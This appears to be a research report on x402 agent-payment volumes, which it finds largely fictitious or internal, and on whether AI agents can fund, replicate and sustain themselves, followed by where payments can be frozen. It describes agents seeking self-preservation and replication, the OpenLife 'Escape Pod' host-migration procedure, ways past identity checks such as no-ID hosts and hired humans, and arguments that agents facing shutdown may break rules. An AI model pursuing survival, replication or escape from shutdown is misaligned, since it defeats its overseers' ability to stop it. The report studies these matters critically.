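A payment is internal if the payer and recipient belong to the same linked group but some money leaves the group. The largest example is the operator lnpay. A funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's collecting address. That address received $415,765 and sent 98.34% of it back to the funder. Because the rest went elsewhere, these payments count as internal rather than fictitious.

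Everything else is unattributed, meaning the researchers found no link between payer and recipient. A group of wallets run by t54, an AWS customer, and an operator called lucyos made 29.5 million payments. Only 272,779 of these, or 0.9%, went to addresses outside the group, and those count as unattributed. The recipients may be independent sellers or wallets that nobody has connected to the group yet.

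| Tier | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | $23.86 million | 54.08% |
| Internal to a linked group | 63.78% | $7.42 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | $12.84 million | 29.09% |

The internal tier may have an innocent explanation. A wallet company might fill real customers' wallets from one treasury and collect their payments at its own address. Ling and colleagues make no claim about any operator's intentions or its business off the blockchain. They compare such payments to entries in a payment processor's internal ledger, which don't count as sales by independent merchants.

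Some groups are linked only by shared funding, without a second sign such as money returning to the funder. If all of those groups are really independent buyers and sellers, the fictitious and internal tiers together still make up 72.38% of payments, down from 84.98%.

The researchers also trained a statistical model to classify the 457,400 wallets behind the unattributed payments by their behaviour. It classed 87.82% of them as resembling manufactured activity. This result deserves little weight, because the researchers trained the model on 438 wallets that people had labelled by their behaviour, and a real agent also pays small, regular amounts at all hours. The researchers warn of this bias and exclude the result from their main figures.

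### Between $188,000 and $20 million

Independent spending on Base was at most $20,258,746 over the 280 days, because the rest of the recorded spending was provably fictitious. This ceiling counts every internal payment as independent. Excluding those payments lowers it to $12.8 million.

For the lower bound, Ling and colleagues counted only unattributed payments to sellers listed in Coinbase's directory, the Bazaar. These came to $187,861, or about $671 a day. The upper bound is 108 times as high, and blockchain records can't show where the true figure lies between the two.

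The $671 a day covers every kind of named service, from web searches to model calls. If all of it had gone on inference, it could have paid for about 28 agents running around the clock at the dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for one model. The ceiling is about $72,000 a day, enough for roughly 3,000 such agents.

Even the lower bound isn't a guaranteed minimum, because a seller could buy from itself with a wallet that has no visible link to it, and the researchers would count the payment as independent. But they also could not count real sales by sellers outside the directory. The figure is best read as the amount for which there is some positive evidence of a sale.

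Only 1.4% of the $13.3 million paid to advertised services was unattributed. The rest came from wallets paying themselves or from linked groups.

### The price of a large count

An operator can produce millions of payments cheaply because the facilitator pays the network fee. From a sample of 39 transactions, Ling and colleagues estimate the fee at $8.46 \times 10^{-7}$ ether per payment, so the whole count would cost

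$$136{,}708{,}672 \times 8.46 \times 10^{-7} \approx 116 \text{ ether}$$

or about $355,583 at the ether prices of the period. The 39 transactions all came from one day in June. A larger sample of 612, spread over facilitators and months, gave only $142,996, probably a better estimate. Wang and colleagues found that facilitators had spent over $202,000 on fees for a different set of 119 million transactions on Base and Solana, which is in the same range. All three figures come to well under a cent per payment.

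The operator has to supply the money that circulates but gets nearly all of it back. In lnpay's case, only $6,917 failed to return after 31.6 million payments. Operators have an incentive to do this because public rankings order services by number of payments, and some cryptocurrency projects use rising totals to promote their tokens.

The end of free settlement provides a rough test of this explanation. Coinbase's facilitator began charging $0.001 per payment on 1 January 2026, and the researchers estimate that daily payments then fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting fall in the period. At that rate, lnpay's payments would have cost around $31,500 in fees. But several operators were winding down around the same time, so the fee may have caused only part of the fall.

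The number of buyers was already shrinking while payments rose sharply. Between October and December 2025, the number of wallets making payments fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. The growth therefore came from more payments per wallet rather than more customers.

### Listed services and paid services

Sellers have advertised far more than they have sold. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings in the Bazaar that accepted payment on Base.

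| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings that accept payment on Base | 25,163 |
| Separate addresses to which those listings direct payment | 811 |
| Addresses that had ever received a payment | 624 |
| Addresses that had received at least $10 | 249 |

Two websites that produce listings from templates accounted for 77% of the total and had earned about $2,234 between them. The 624 addresses that had received anything had median lifetime earnings of $3.96. Someone testing a new service could easily spend that much, so the $10 threshold is more informative than a first payment.

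The researchers also sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the listings. Of these, 805 answered, but only 474 replied with a price and a request for payment. Some of the others may still work, because the test used the kind of request a browser sends to fetch a page, while a model call normally sends a prompt. The test would also have missed sellers that, like NanoGPT, quote a price only to programs that ask for one.

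### Why the published totals disagree

The total the press quotes most often comes from x402's official website. Particle News' *Coinbase’s x402 tops 100 million transactions on Base*, published in June 2026, gives it as 72.41 million payments worth $24.24 million in the latest 30 days. But Ling and colleagues counted an average of only 145,500 payments a day on Base between January and June, or about 4.4 million in 30 days. The website's total is much closer to their count of 64.3 million for November 2025. The most likely explanation is that the website was still showing a total from the late-2025 peak. In October 2026, iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* attributed nearly the same numbers to July.

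In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine compares the website's $24 million with two smaller figures for what he takes to be the same 30 days. Blockchain data from the firm Allium showed about $3 million, and filtering out wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to inflate volume, reduced that to $1.6 million. If the website's total was out of date, part of the gap comes from comparing different months. Levine invests in cryptocurrency companies, so he has no obvious motive to understate the market.

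Filters also differ in how much they remove. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on data from the analytics firm Artemis, excludes wash trading and tests but counts 109.6 million payments worth $15.0 million. That is more than five times the 20.5 million payments that Ling and colleagues leave unattributed on Base, so Artemis presumably includes most payments within linked groups. The two totals are much closer in dollars because payments within linked groups are mostly tiny.

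Some of the best data from after June comes from Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), published by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs. Hodge counted $52.7 million in payments on Base, Solana and Polygon up to September 2026. After he removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two wallets, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained. These filters are weaker than tracing the money. For example, 337 wallets paid lnpay's address, so it could have met the ten-buyer minimum.

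Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, puts Chainalysis's total at about 138.5 million x402 transactions on Base by the end of September 2026. That is barely more than Ling and colleagues had counted by 23 June, although Chainalysis started four months earlier and finished three months later. The two groups must define x402 transactions differently.

| Source | Networks | Period | Payments | Value |
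|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana | Same period | 49.5 million, an upper limit | $9.0 million |
| Visa, after filtering | Mainly Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Hodge, before filtering | Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
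| Ishtiaque, from Chainalysis | Base | May 2025 to September 2026 | 138.5 million | Not given |

Summer figures suggest that activity picked up again. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* cites Token Terminal data showing 66.3 million payments in 90 days. The busiest week of the year had 8.7 million payments worth about $367,950, an average of about four cents each. These totals are unfiltered, so they can't show whether the increase came from buyers or from another round of payments between linked wallets.

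Chainalysis considers wallet refills better evidence of adoption. According to a Turkish news article, *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, 89.3% of wallets first funded in the second quarter of 2026 received more money within 30 days, up from 70.6% of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025. But Chainalysis included only wallets that had paid on at least two days, which favours wallets with manufactured activity. In Ling and colleagues' data, about 98% of wallets in the fictitious and internal tiers paid on more than one day, compared with 27% of all wallets.

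### A few companies carry most payments

Ling and colleagues counted payments on Base and found that Coinbase's facilitator submitted 63.54% of them and PayAI 17%. On Solana, a facilitator called Dexter submitted 67.72%, PayAI 29% and Coinbase less than 2%. In their security study, Ling and colleagues instead cite public dashboards from mid-May 2026 that combine all networks, where Coinbase had 32.7%, Dexter 24.7% and PayAI 13.5%, or 71% in total.

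Most of this difference comes from the choice of networks. The dashboards put 54% of payments on Base and 35% on Solana. With its share on each network, Coinbase should have about

$$0.54 \times 63.54\% + 0.35 \times 1.68\% \approx 34.9\%$$

of the total, close to the reported 32.7%. The same calculation gives Dexter about 24%, which also fits. It gives PayAI about 20%, well above the reported 13.5%, so the dates or counting rules must matter too.

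Counting addresses instead of companies would hide this concentration, because Coinbase's facilitator submits payments from 40 addresses. It would also hide concentration among buyers. Half of the payments on Base came from 112 wallets, but when Ling and colleagues grouped the wallets by operator, three operators accounted for more than half. On Solana, a single address received 64.52% of payments, and one funder supplied the first money to 57% of the paying wallets.

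Estimates of network shares also vary. Wang and colleagues cite a combined 97.13% for Base and Solana, while the May dashboards imply 89%, with Polygon at 10%. Polygon's share may have grown since then. Sandmark reported in August, in *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026), that Polygon was taking most of the growth in payments once wash trading was excluded.

USDC accounted for 98.8% of the value on Ethereum-type networks in the May dashboards and 99.6% across the three networks that Hodge examined, so its issuer, Circle, could freeze almost all of the money involved. These figures exclude the XRP Ledger, a separate blockchain where buyers pay in its own currency, XRP, or in another company's stablecoin. Adrian, in *x402-Zahlungen*, reports nearly 12 million x402 payments there by 3 October 2026, a number taken from a dashboard run by t54.

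### Who is paying, and for what

A blockchain record does not show who controls a wallet, what they bought, or whether the payer is an AI agent. A scheduled script, a load test and an agent choosing among sellers all leave the same trace. Some data services fill these gaps with assumptions. For example, Dune, whose data many analysts use, classifies these payments in its documentation as business-to-business commerce and marks the label as high-confidence.

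Hodge tried to estimate how much of the $25.6 million left after his screening came from agents. His looser test accepted wallets whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. His stricter test also required activity over several months and either a listing in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for about $154,000 (0.6%) under the stricter test and about $1.9 million (7.5%) under the looser one, over some 16 months.

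Both tests would exclude an agent that buys every answer from one seller at a flat price, such as Agent402's one cent, because its payments never vary. Hodge acknowledges that he may be undercounting for this reason. An ordinary script calling a model that charges by the token could pass the looser test, because the price would change with the length of each answer. Hodge estimates that agents moved only $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, for all services combined. If inference cost each agent a dollar an hour, that would pay for 7 to 15 agents running continuously.

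The timing of payments suggests that people are behind much of the genuine demand. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each wallet's activity rose and fell over the day, where 0 means a constant rate. For wallets paying advertised services outside any known group, the median was 0.79, compared with 0.12 for the internal tier and 0.08 for the fictitious tier. We would expect a daily rhythm if developers started agents or scripts while awake and activity fell while they slept, though a program could also be scheduled to run only at certain hours.

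Information about inference specifically is scarce. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese trade article, reports that Chainalysis found inference to be the largest category of purchase, ahead of data and search, but gives no number of payments or dollar total for it. Most press reports repeat that US wallets made 88.1% of inference payments and Chinese wallets made 0.1%, but these percentages cover only payments that Chainalysis could locate and don't measure the size of the market. According to iProUP, Chainalysis's head of research, Eric Jardine, said the Chinese share may be low because Chinese developers use open models that they can run on their own hardware.

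Hodge groups inference with other AI and agent services, a category that became prominent again on Base in mid-2026 through a single payment router. Adrian reports that an engineering head at RippleX, Ripple's developer arm, attributed most payments on the XRP Ledger to data and inference. The engineering head didn't separate the two, and his company has an interest in the network's success.

The `upto` scheme, which charges for actual use, is the pricing method best suited to inference, but sellers in Coinbase's directory had earned almost nothing from it by June 2026. That month, Ling and colleagues found 259 listings that offered it, of which 185 came from one address that had never received a payment. The 11 addresses behind the listings had earned at most $1,040.63, including from services sold at fixed prices. Total inference sales could be much higher, because Coinbase had announced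 its version of the scheme only in April and many sellers charge a flat price for model calls.

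## Agents tested or deployed with their own money

Blockchain records can show what a wallet spent, but not whether an agent earned the money or a developer kept topping it up. To find out, someone has to give an agent a budget and watch what it does. A few researchers have done this, and several developers have published accounts of agents that they say cover their own costs.

### Four levels and two conditions

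Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels of independence, each of which adds an ability to the ones before it.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Use software and carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold and spend money, and earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down its server or closes its account |
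| 3. Replicating | Start copies on new servers and pass on its keys, memory and instructions | Hosts remove copies faster than the agent can start them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own code and methods, test the changes and undo bad ones | Nothing that one company or authority can do alone |

At every level, Qu and colleagues assume that the developer sets the agent's goal, such as making money or staying running, and the agent doesn't rewrite it. They acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Real agents don't acquire these abilities in order, and some can copy themselves or rewrite parts of their own instructions while a person still pays their bills.

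An agent reaches level 2 when it breaks even, meaning that its expected revenue covers its inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues cite a developer, Benavides, whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. An agent with that revenue, running on MiniMax M2.5 at about $1 an hour, would have

$$\$200 - (168 \times \$1) = \$32$$

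left at the end of the week. That $32 would have to pay for anything the hourly figure omits, such as a server or paid tools. Failed attempts wouldn't add much to the bill of an agent that already runs around the clock, but they would leave it less time for paid work.

This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different systems. Benavides reported the revenue in a LinkedIn post, and Qu and colleagues don't give that agent's costs. One good week is also weak evidence that the next will be good, especially when the income depends on a platform continuing to pay for thousands of machine-written posts.

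Level 3 has a condition of its own:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ is the rate at which the agent gets new copies running, and $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$ is the rate at which hosts and others shut copies down. Suppose each copy starts four more a month on average and faces takedowns at an average rate of three a month. The condition holds, but a family that begins with one copy could still die out early through bad luck. If all these events were independent, the chance of this would be 75% by the standard formula for such a process. Starting with ten copies would lower it to $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%.

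Takedowns are unlikely to be independent, though, because copies that share a host or buy all their inference from the same seller can all stop on the same day.

Buying inference does nothing by itself to meet this condition. An agent with a year of prepaid inference would still stop if its host switched off the server that sends its prompts and stores its memory and wallet key.

### What freelance work would pay

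The Remote Labor Index is the best available test of whether agents can do work that people pay for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. The projects include software, architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

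Qu and colleagues cite a top score of 2.5%, from the benchmark's release in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has since reported a top score of 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Some press reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and that the score would be 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. A score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators probably finished the remaining projects later.

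Each model could spend up to 24 hours on a project, with more than 30 professional applications and, when it needed one, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticized the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Part of the improvement therefore comes from better equipment, and an agent short of money might have to do without some of it.

Qu and colleagues complain that no thorough benchmark measures both what an agent earns and what it spends. The Remote Labor Index doesn't either, but its published figures allow a rough estimate. If a client pays the full price for acceptable work and nothing otherwise, an agent breaks even when

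$$p \times V \geq K$$

where $p$ is its success rate, $V$ the price of the project and $K$ what it spends on each attempt. Scale AI, which developed the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, gives a median price of $200. The mean is about $600, since 新智元 puts the total value at a little over $144,000. The center capped spending at $150 a project for Fable 5, which charges more per token, and at $50 for the other models.

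| Model | Success rate | Spending cap per project | Expected pay at the median price | Expected pay at the mean price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $32 | $95 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $17 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $13 | $38 |

At the median price, all three models would lose money if they spent up to the cap. At the mean price, Opus 4.8 would roughly break even. The center set the caps high enough that most projects would finish below them, so actual costs would usually be lower.

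But the mean depends on a few expensive projects, and the calculation assumes that a model is as likely to succeed at those as at cheap ones. The center's finding that success rates didn't fall as projects took people longer gives this some support. The calculation also leaves out costs that a freelancer would have. The benchmark provides the work, so models don't pay to find clients or pay a platform's commission, and the caps appear to exclude the cost of the graphics processor. Fable 5 would also have disappointed about 84% of its clients, and few freelancers with that record could keep getting work.

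An agent could improve its odds by taking only the kinds of job it does well. To do that, it would need to recognize good work, which may be hard for AI agents. The center's automated judge, itself an AI agent, accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as the human evaluators did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished bathroom, and someone had to open its 3D model to discover that the model was misshapen.

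### Six agents with $600 each

An agent that has to support itself must find something that people will pay for, without being given a brief or a price. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving six agents $600 each and no assigned task. An agent would stop when its money ran out. The paper covers about twelve weeks of the experiment, up to mid-June 2026.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services and other tools and prompts it at regular intervals. Of the six agents, two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4, and one used a smaller model on local hardware. Each had a long-term memory and could rewrite the files that described its identity and habits.

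None of the six earned enough to continue before its $600 ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept them going with an allowance of $15 a day. The first agent, sami, later collected its essays into a short book, and in mid-June a stranger bought a copy for $5. Masumori and colleagues count this as the first money an OpenLife agent earned on its own. To replace the allowance, sami would have to sell three copies a day at $5 each, before any platform fees. Some of the interest in the book may also be due to the novelty of an AI author.

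One agent initially woke every five minutes and used most of its daily budget overnight, because it paid a few cents each time to start up and go back to sleep. The researchers fixed this by lengthening the interval between wake-ups.

*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post on the samiopenlife blog, which is in sami's name, gives a different account of the money. The only income it lists is a $50 contract for building a bot, from the agent's second week. The spending figure looks like 79 days multiplied by a $30 daily budget, not a sum of receipts. By Masumori and colleagues' figures, $600 plus a month of the $15 allowance would total less than $1,100. Their report excludes income from tasks they assigned, so the $50 might be compatible with it if they had arranged the job. The post also asks readers to buy a $5 publication, so it is partly an advertisement.

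Still, it usefully lists what sami tried. One publishing site banned its account after about 30 days of regular posts and another suspended it, both without explanation. A third limited how often it could post. On one marketplace for AI agents, clients rejected all its bids, and on another no jobs appeared. Benavides's agent could have been banned in the same way, even after a good first week.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons the agents failed to earn money. The agents weren't good enough at sustained work that nobody had assigned, and they had few ways to get paid in the outside world. Only the first problem eased as the researchers improved the software. They also observe that models that can solve assigned problems are much worse at finding problems whose solution would help them survive. The Remote Labor Index doesn't test this ability, so its scores probably overstate what the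 same models could earn unaided.

The experiment had no control group, and the researchers kept changing the software. In late April, they removed OpenClaw's default instruction against pursuing self-preservation, replication or resources, and told the agents that they were artificial life. Activity not prompted by a message then rose steeply. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the agents' behaviour came from their circumstances and how much from the new instructions. This uncertainty matters less for the financial result, because even agents encouraged to support themselves couldn't do so.

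The agents were also easy to mislead. One received an API key in an email from a stranger and used it to run a command without confirming who the sender was. Nothing serious followed, but an agent that did the same while holding the only key to its wallet could lose everything in it.

### Renting servers and making copies

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, covers the steps an agent would need to spread to new servers, including obtaining money and computing power and passing identity checks. Models had particular trouble with the identity checks. Those models are now old, but OpenLife suggests the problem remained in 2026. Masumori and colleagues report that phone verification, CAPTCHAs and similar sign-up barriers kept their agents out of services, and that humans created accounts for them.

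An agent with money could try to hire someone to get past such a barrier. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform where agents hire people for physical tasks. But if an agent paid a person to open an account, the agent would still depend on a human account holder.

Some server hosts accept bitcoin and don't ask who the customer is. A thesis, *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026), tests software that rents servers from these hosts and copies itself onto them. A seedbox is a server that shares files, so the software has a much narrower job than an AI agent. The real program ran in a simulation with replicas of the Bitcoin payment network and a server marketplace called SporeStack.

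In one run, the servers received starting money but no income. They spent the money on copies, as programmed, then expired on a predictable schedule. In the other, they received income, with periods of little or no income, and kept replicating. The minimum income needed to sustain the group is the number of servers multiplied by the daily rent of each, or $5 a day for ten servers at an illustrative $0.50. The simulation supplied ten times the minimum to allow for losses in distributing the money. The thesis shows that copying can work when money is plentiful, but leaves open whether any real service could earn that much.

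The OpenLife agents designed a procedure, called the Escape Pod, for moving to a new host. If an agent's host failed, an encrypted copy of the agent could start elsewhere only after the other agents agreed that the host had failed. This check would help prevent two copies from spending from one wallet. Masumori and colleagues don't report that any agent has used the procedure to survive a shutdown.

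Roland Bewick, a developer at the Bitcoin wallet software company Alby, reports a real purchase by his OpenClaw agent. Alby (2026) describes the agent as the first to create a "child" bot and pay for its own infrastructure over the Lightning Network. According to the podcast episode *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, the agent rented a server from the hosting company LNVPS, funded the child and bought AI credits, none of which required an identity check. The credits came from PayPerQ, the inference seller that makes accounts optional.

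If this account is accurate, an agent has already bought both inference and a server without giving either seller a name, but that doesn't show the agent was independent. Bewick calls the work his agent onboarding project, and the episode's summary says he taught the agent to use bitcoin. In another interview, *Paying for OpenClaw and AI Models*, the agent is a personal assistant that handles his email and research. Bewick presumably supplied its first bitcoin, and neither source mentions any income, so the agent seems to have bought the server much as an employee buys a train ticket with a company card.

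One copy also does not show how often the agent could make more copies, or how long they would survive. Alby has a commercial interest in the story too. Its *Bitcoin payments in OpenClaw the fast and secure way* promotes the company's software as a way for agents to pay. Outsiders can check little about Bitcoin payments over Lightning, so the best confirmation would come from LNVPS and PayPerQ.

Bewick argues that an agent shouldn't use its owner's credit card, because this ties everything the agent does to the owner's name. A separate wallet hides that connection from the seller, but Bewick would still be the person who set the agent up, which is relevant to who answers for what it does.

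### Agents that stop when they can't pay

Conway Research describes its product *Automaton* as an agent that creates its own wallet, pays for its computing and stops when its balance reaches zero. The company advertises it as the first AI that can "earn its own existence" without needing a human.

An Automaton adjusts its spending to its balance. With enough money, it uses a leading model and wakes often. As the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops nonessential tasks. At the lowest level before shutdown, it uses as little inference as it can and looks for any source of revenue. This is a sensible way to make money last, although a cheaper model may be worse at earning more.

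People are still involved at several points. When the program first runs, the creator enters their blockchain address and a first prompt telling the agent what to do. The creator can inspect every change the agent makes to its code and can add money with a single command. The money in the wallet could therefore come from the creator, and Conway Research publishes no earnings figures that would show otherwise.

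A successful Automaton can start a child, fund its wallet and write its first prompt, so the design has the main ability of level 3. But Automatons run on Conway Cloud, whose servers the project's creator buys. If the children run there too, Conway could presumably stop them and their parent all at once, however fast they were multiplying. Conway Cloud also sells access to models such as Claude and GPT, so Conway probably has accounts with the companies behind them. If so, an Automaton can do without its own accounts only because Conway has them.

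COAI Research, which studies AI safety, criticizes the Automaton's design in *Position*. It argues that an agent facing shutdown has a reason to break its rules if doing so brings in money. The Automaton's rules forbid harm, fraud and spam, even if obeying them means shutdown, and the agent may not edit the file that contains them. COAI Research argues that an agent could still find self-serving readings of words such as "harm", and that the software protecting the file is part of a system the agent can otherwise modify.

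The argument is plausible, but COAI Research didn't test an Automaton, and it concedes that current versions probably can't do serious harm. OpenLife provides only indirect evidence. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to seize resources or escape controls, although the agents knew they could run out of money. But the agents had a daily allowance for much of the period, and the researchers could halt any of them. In an earlier simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, some language-model agents attacked competitors when resources were scarce.

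A few reports come from agents that supposedly pay for their own computing. One of them, Fortune Cat's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, describes more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud and a remaining balance of about $7.61, which would last less than eight hours at a dollar an hour. The balance doesn't show how much of the money the agent earned, and nobody appears to have verified that an agent wrote the post without help.

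Platforms that let customers launch such agents report many failures. build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that have stopped. Most entries give a number of work cycles and a last message. One agent had just added a subscription form to its website when its deposit ran out. Users shut down some of the others, and one entry appears to be a test program that only wrote the date to a file and went back to sleep.

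This list contains only agents that stopped, so it can't be used to calculate a survival rate. A founder's Product Hunt launch post for a service of this kind reported that 13 of 23 agents had stopped. One had spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week. Another had built 35 browser games in search of revenue. The ten still running hadn't necessarily earned anything, since some may have had deposits left.

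### Money from tokens and trading

Truth Terminal may be the exception to this record of losses. Qu and colleagues describe it as a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and they cite a 2025 BBC article whose headline calls it a "crypto millionaire". A million dollars would pay for about 114 years of inference at a dollar an hour.

That comparison assumes that the chatbot controls the money and could sell its holdings at their paper value. Qu and colleagues classify Truth Terminal as only partly self-sovereign. They add that most such agents depend on one source of income, usually issuing a meme coin, a token whose price depends mainly on public attention. This income can be very large and then disappear. It also depends on fame, so another agent can't count on repeating it.

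Spore.fun goes further by letting agents reproduce and compete in a shared environment. Qu and colleagues say it, too, has limited ability to support itself or adapt. They cite a 2024 post on the project's own website, and don't report what its agents earned or who could switch them off.

Trading is another possible source of income, and many cryptocurrency projects advertise agents that invest. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveys more than 1,900 projects labelled as AI and examines ten investment agents closely, using data from October 2024 to November 2025. Most agents didn't make trades on their own. Developers told the researchers that even on platforms with over 17,000 launched agents, the great majority were "basic API integrations". Agents may have improved since then, but a project's own description is poor evidence that its agent trades, let alone that it makes a profit.

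### Who paid, and who checked

The table compares the main cases. "Not established" means that the sources cited here don't settle the point.

| Case | First funds | Host | Instructions | Who could stop it | Did it cover its costs? | Who vouches for the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLife | The researchers, $600 per agent | Arranged by the researchers | The researchers' prompt, plus files the agents rewrote | The researchers | No | The researchers |
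| Alby's agent | Presumably Bewick | LNVPS | Bewick | Presumably Bewick or LNVPS | No income reported | Bewick and Alby |
| Automaton | Not established; the creator can add money | Conway Cloud | The creator's first prompt | Presumably Conway, as host | No earnings reported | Conway Research; COAI Research examined only the design |
| Truth Terminal | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Possibly, if it controls its reported wealth | The BBC, as cited by Qu and colleagues |
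| Spore.fun | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | The project itself |

OpenLife provides the strongest evidence of these cases, even though the people who ran it also wrote the report. Masumori and colleagues had little to gain from reporting that their agents couldn't support themselves, and they describe the help the agents received. Developers who promote an agent as independent have an incentive to report that it supports itself. To verify that claim, an auditor would need the wallet's full history, the hosting and inference bills, and a record of everyone who could log in to the server or copy the key.

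Without records like these, stories tend to become exaggerated as people retell them. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* wrongly says that the OpenLife researchers "walked away" after giving six agents $600 each. It says five ran out of money while sami supported itself by looking for software bounties, bidding for jobs and selling books, but sami had been receiving an allowance since 9 May. The article took its account from a thread on X and advised readers to treat the details with care. It describes a later date than the researchers' report, so sami may have sold more books by then.

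## Where a payment can be refused, frozen or traced

The OpenLife agents ran on an allowance, so the researchers could stop them by ending it. An agent with its own money is harder to stop. Someone could switch off its server, but would have to find it first. The money may be easier to find, because it passes through several companies between a bank account and the firm that runs the model. Qu and colleagues write that cryptographic wallets "cannot be disabled at the protocol level". That is true of the private key, which nobody can revoke, but Circle can freeze a USDC balance.

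The table lists the parties that can intervene, in the order in which the money reaches them.

| Party | What it can do | What it must know first | Who can have it act | What a buyer could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp | Refuse to sell | Who the customer is | The company itself or an authority | Cryptocurrency earned or received from others |
| Wallet company | Refuse to sign | That a payment breaks a rule | The customer, the company or a court | Self-custody |
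| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze a balance | The address | A court or government authority; Tether also acts on its own | A currency without an issuer |
| Blockchain operator | Delay or leave out a transaction | The address or transaction | The operator or an authority | Another network |
| Facilitator | Decline to submit a payment | That an address is on a list | The company or an authority | A seller with a different facilitator or none |
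| Seller | Refuse a request or cancel credit | The address, or what the buyer is doing | The seller, its suppliers or a court | Another seller |
| Company running the model | Cut off the reseller | That prompts sent by the reseller break its rules | The company or a court | Another reseller or model |

### The on-ramp and the wallet company

Clarke writes in *Can AI Agents Buy Crypto?*, a guide on the payment company Banxa's website, that the identity checks at an on-ramp also cover where a customer's money came from. Clarke expects people to pass these checks and let agents spend from their accounts within limits.

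An on-ramp can refuse a customer before any money moves, but it can't take back USDC it has already delivered. It also isn't involved when an agent earns cryptocurrency from another user. Clarke notes that agents operate much more freely when the money is already on a blockchain.

The company behind a managed wallet can refuse a payment by declining to sign it. Coinbase may not have this power over its Agentic Wallets, launched in February 2026. According to Clarke, their keys sit in secure hardware, so the agent can sign for itself and Coinbase doesn't hold them. Whether Coinbase can still block a payment depends on who can change the code in that hardware.

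### How an issuer freezes an address

Besides every holder's balance, the USDC contract keeps a list of blocked addresses. In its technical documentation, Circle calls the role that can edit this list the "blacklister", and Circle controls that role. Leaving aside nonces and time limits, a transfer of $v$ USDC from address $a$ to address $b$ succeeds only if

$$\text{the signature is valid} \;\wedge\; \text{balance}(a) \geq v \;\wedge\; a \notin L \;\wedge\; b \notin L \;\wedge\; \text{the contract is not paused}$$

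where $L$ is the list of blocked addresses and $\wedge$ means "and". The buyer's key affects only whether the signature is valid. Circle controls both the list and the pause.

Suppose an agent with $50 in USDC tries to buy a model call after Circle has blocked its address. The agent can still produce a valid signature, but the USDC contract will reject the transfer. A facilitator that simulates the transfer first should detect the failure and report the payment to the seller as invalid. The agent can't move the $50 until Circle lifts the block, but it can still spend any other currency at that address, and it can generate a new address and earn money there.

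If Circle blocked a seller's address, none of the seller's customers could pay it there in USDC. Circle can also pause every USDC transfer on a given network, which it intends to do only for serious bugs and stolen keys.

Circle cannot freeze individual tokens. According to its policy on blocked addresses, a block covers all the USDC an address controls, whether it came from lawful or unlawful sources. If a wallet company keeps many customers' funds at one address, one agent's misconduct could stop every agent using that address from paying.

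Tether's contract for its stablecoin, USDT, works similarly but also has a function that destroys the balance of a blocked address. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, says only Tether can call this function. After destroying a balance, Tether can issue the same amount to a victim or the police. In 2025, Tether destroyed about 56% as much value as it froze.

Qu and colleagues suggest that the law should attach enforceable duties to an agent's assets and provide a power to freeze or seize them. It is already technically possible to freeze an agent's USDC.

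### Circle waits for an order and Tether often doesn't

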